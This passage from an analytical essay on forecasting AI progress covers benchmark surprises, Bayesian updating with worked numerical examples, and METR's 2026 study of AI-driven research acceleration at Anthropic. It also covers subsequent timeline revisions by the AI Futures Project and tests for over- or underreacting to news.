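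The jumps had shared causes, so they count as fewer independent pieces of evidence, but they were still large. Someone forecasting a benchmark a year ahead should therefore give some probability to a gain several times the recent trend. Two jumps in five years would suggest about a one-in-three chance of another on some benchmark in a given year. The chance for any one benchmark is lower, because these two stand out in hindsight from many tests. Even so, the 2021 forecasters gave such a jump almost no probability. A forecaster who expects several benchmarks to share a cause should also widen her forecast for their average, because their surprises will not cancel out.

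Researchers also build benchmarks from problems that AI is just beginning to solve, and companies then work on those problems, so scores on these benchmarks will rise faster than ability at tasks without a benchmark. This accounts for some of the misses, but forecasters could have allowed for it. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Forecasters could have collected such histories as a reference class for new benchmarks, which would probably have made their upper tails fatter.

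A high benchmark score also doesn't establish a broad ability. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code, and that a model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument. The lack of any large effect on GDP or employment is consistent with this objection. Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence, because customers pay for something other than test scores, but it depends heavily on a few companies and their prices. If the claimed solutions to open maths problems hold up, they would weaken the objection within mathematics, where Todd had expected a wider gap between answering hard test questions and discovering something new.

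The case for putting more probability on very fast progress is therefore good for benchmark scores, fair for revenue and weak for economy-wide effects. It doesn't justify multiplying every forecaster's probabilities for early dates by the same factor, because the 2025 respondents' intervals for benchmarks were already about the right width and widening them would have made the forecasts worse.

The record is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. One unresolved tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1%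 chance and experts 9%. On the four AI results, the experts' probabilities were better than the superforecasters' by a combined factor of 65 if the results were independent, but by less than four if they amounted to one surprise like the Olympiad medal. This is a reason to favour the experts' forecasts on the next benchmark, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 9% on the Bostrom question.

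## Revising a forecast after a surprise

When something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely, she has to decide how much to change her forecast. She can calculate this with Bayes' rule once she knows how likely the result was under each of her models.

Suppose she gives 10% weight to a feedback model, in which AI speeds up AI research, and 90% to a steady trend. A study then finds that progress has sped up sharply. That finding had a 30% chance if the feedback model is right and a 1.1% chance if the steady trend is. All of these numbers are illustrative. The overall chance of the finding was

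0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1.1% = 3.0% + 1.0% = 4.0%.

The feedback model accounts for three of those four percentage points, so its weight rises to about 75%. The table shows other starting weights and the chance that a milestone arrives within two years, which is again 30% under the feedback model and 0.1% under the steady trend.

| Weight on feedback before | Chance of the finding | Weight after | Two-year chance before | Two-year chance after |
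|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 22% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 59% | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 75% | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 87% | 6.1% | 26.2% |
| 50% | 15.6% | 96% | 15.1% | 28.9% |

The finding multiplies the odds on feedback by 27 in every row, but someone who started at 1% still thinks feedback is unlikely. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the finding is under one model than the other, not on how unlikely it was overall. If it had a 4% chance under both models, it would be just as surprising but would not change the weights.

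The forecaster also has to allow for mistakes in the study. If the study always detects a real speed-up but also reports one 5% of the time when there is none, the finding has a 33.5% chance under feedback and a 6.0% chance under the steady trend. The weight on feedback then rises only to 38%, or to 27% if the false-positive rate is 10%.

The forecaster can also go wrong by leaving out a model, because progress can speed up without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before answering. Suppose the forecaster moves 10% of her weight from the steady trend to a model in which a new training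 method speeds up progress, and that model gives the finding a 20% chance. She then ends up with 51% on feedback instead of 75%, and 34% on the new method.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Forecasters faced a surprise of this kind in November 2026. Anthropic had promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that point and, as 80,000 Hours recounts, invited METR to examine the claim. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though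 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models.

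The 95% interval does not include the uncertainty from METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's overall judgement is about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it applies only to well-specified tasks.

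#### How much of it comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but 80,000 Hours says these could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026.

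Employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's productivity is different from the company's pace. These figures could still be compatible with the smaller ones. If half of a research project's time is spent on experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast.

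The acceleration may be smaller than METR's estimate, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But future progress could be faster than the estimate suggests if AI takes over more of the research. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

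#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

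Anthropic did not stop METR from criticising it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR reached its conclusions before Anthropic redacted the evidence, so the redactions limit what readers can verify more than what METR could know. But readers cannot work out how likely the hidden evidence was under each model. They have to judge how often METR would reach this conclusion if the conclusion were false, which is the error rate in the earlier example.

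### How the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts. They estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone by taking 80% of the increase from the old pace of 1 to 1.9, which is 0.72, and adding it to the old pace. Anthropic also published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, but that figure included acceleration from all causes.

| Overall pace | Speed-up from AI if it causes 50% of the acceleration | Speed-up from AI if it causes 80% |
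|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

How surprising the acceleration was depends on the size of the speed-up. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4% chance. That figure came from the AI Futures Model, which, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave a probability of less than 4% for a speed-up of at least 1.7. Kokotajlo himself may have thought it somewhat more likely, since the model's authors usually adjust its output by hand. A speed-up of 1.3 would have been much less surprising.

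In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030. In November, both moved their medians to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They used several methods, and treated METR's study as the most important single piece of evidence.

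| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

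The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. An error in one company's figures could change several rows at once.

Keeping only the runs that match an observation is a crude form of Bayes' rule that gives each run a weight of one or zero. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates became later because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining runs.

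Keeping only the runs with a speed-up near 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as more certain than METR does. Suppose that 4% of runs have a speed-up near 1.7 and 30% have one near 1.3, and that METR's finding is five times as likely in the faster runs. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood gives 20 for the faster runs and 30 for the slower ones, so the slower runs should get 60% of the two groups' combined weight. A forecaster who discards them will get dates that are too early.

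Forecasts of faster research now and of a later intelligence explosion also need separate revisions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an explosion after that. He makes the strong update because AI is already helping more than he expected and is improving faster. An explosion depends both on AI helping with research and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and a large speed-up today is weaker evidence about the second.

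### Overreaction or overdue correction

Zvi thinks forecasters are right to shorten their timelines, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. The case for a smaller update is that the evidence comes from one company, which removed much of it, and concerns tasks that are easy to score. Naam cites data on messier real work inside OpenAI and Google, which give good reason to doubt that benchmark gains transfer fully to research. These data are weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic.

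Others think the correction was late. Zvi made only minor changes after the study because he had already made large ones. He points out that the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks earlier, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that AI companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months. Even so, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

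Anthropic had already estimated the overall acceleration at 1.7 before METR published its headline figure of 1.9, so a forecaster who had taken Anthropic's estimate into account should not have updated far. METR mainly added its judgements that computing power did not cause the acceleration, that AI probably did, and that no bottleneck was in sight, all of which depend heavily on the redacted evidence. A large update in November was therefore reasonable for someone who had distrusted Anthropic's figures but trusts METR, though anyone who had already accepted those figures risks counting the same evidence twice.

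Counting the same evidence twice can have a large effect on a forecast. If the forecaster in the first example has moved from 10% to 75% because of Anthropic's figures, and then treats METR's estimate as a separate finding of equal strength, she ends at 99%. Her second move should be much smaller, because most of METR's benchmark data are the same as Anthropic's.

McCandlish has said that in the coming weeks Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace. Forecasters can write down beforehand how likely various results would be under each of their models, because once they have seen the analysis, they will find it easy to persuade themselves that their preferred model predicted the results.

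### Testing a series of revisions

If a forecaster expects next month's evidence to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the first example, she has a 4% chance of seeing the finding and moving from 10% to 75%. She has a 96% chance of not seeing it, in which case she should move down to 7.3%. The average is

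0.04 × 75% + 0.96 × 7.3% = 10%.

She can be almost sure that her next revision will be downwards and still be coherent, because the rare upward revision is much larger. Someone who revises a lot after surprises but never revises a little when nothing happens will eventually give the feedback model too much weight.

Another test measures how much a forecaster revises her probabilities. If her probability for an event goes from p₀ to p₁, her movement is (p₁ − p₀)², and her uncertainty falls by p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁). The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) showed that these are equal on average for a coherent forecaster. The average of p₁ is p₀, so the average movement is the average of p₁² minus p₀². The average fall in uncertainty is the same, because the p₀ and average p₁ terms cancel.

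In the first example, the average movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.0177. Over several revisions, an analyst adds up the movements and compares the total with the fall in uncertainty from start to finish. If the total is larger on average across many questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news, and if it is smaller, she is underreacting.

Suppose a forecaster's probability that AI-run research arrives by the end of 2028 goes from 50% to 25%, then to 35%, 40% and 70%. Her total movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.165, but her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen by only 0.04. This might suggest overreaction, though it is only one sequence.

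#### Dates that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed direction too. He moved his median for AGI later twice, from 2027 to 2028 and then to December 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes his explanation that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He then moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, in April and August 2026, and did the same for a Superhuman AI Researcher in November.

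The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) made the longest shift to later dates, which the group attributed in significant part to expecting less help from AI before research was fully automated. METR then measured that help, and by the group's reading of the study, it is now five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The December model was therefore probably wrong about this input. That does not show the group was careless in adopting it, since a coherent forecaster will sometimes move away from the truth when the evidence available at the time is misleading.

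A sound forecaster might also, by chance, move a date later twice and then earlier three times. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the April revision as confirmation that they would update in both directions. Updating in both directions is better than a long run of predictable moves in one direction, but five moves cannot show whether their sizes were right. The moves concern three different milestones, and Lifland's revisions don't add much independent evidence because he and Kokotajlo respond to the same events.

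Published medians are also unsuitable for these tests, because a median date can move in a predictable direction. Ben's median wait was 6 years, and he thought it 86.4% likely that the milestone would not arrive within the first two. If it doesn't, his median moves to 7.1 years from the original date even if he learns nothing else. His probability of arrival by year six does pass the test. It falls from 50% to 42% if the milestone doesn't arrive in the first two years and rises to 100% if it does. Weighted by their probabilities, 86.4% and 13.6%, these average to 50%.

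Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus have also moved both later and earlier. These shifts are harder to test because a community median can change when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind.

Even when a forecaster's probabilities are right, her total movement in one sequence of updates can differ greatly from the average. Suppose a coherent forecaster starts at 50% and moves up or down by 25 points with equal chance until she reaches 0% or 100%. Her total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, averages 0.25, which equals her initial uncertainty, but one sequence in eight has a total of at least 0.5. With this much variation, detecting a forecaster who moves 20% too much would take about 77 independent sequences. Publishing a probability for the same event by the same date in every update makes such a test possible. Forecasts on many short-term questions can supply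 the sequences long before transformative AI arrives.
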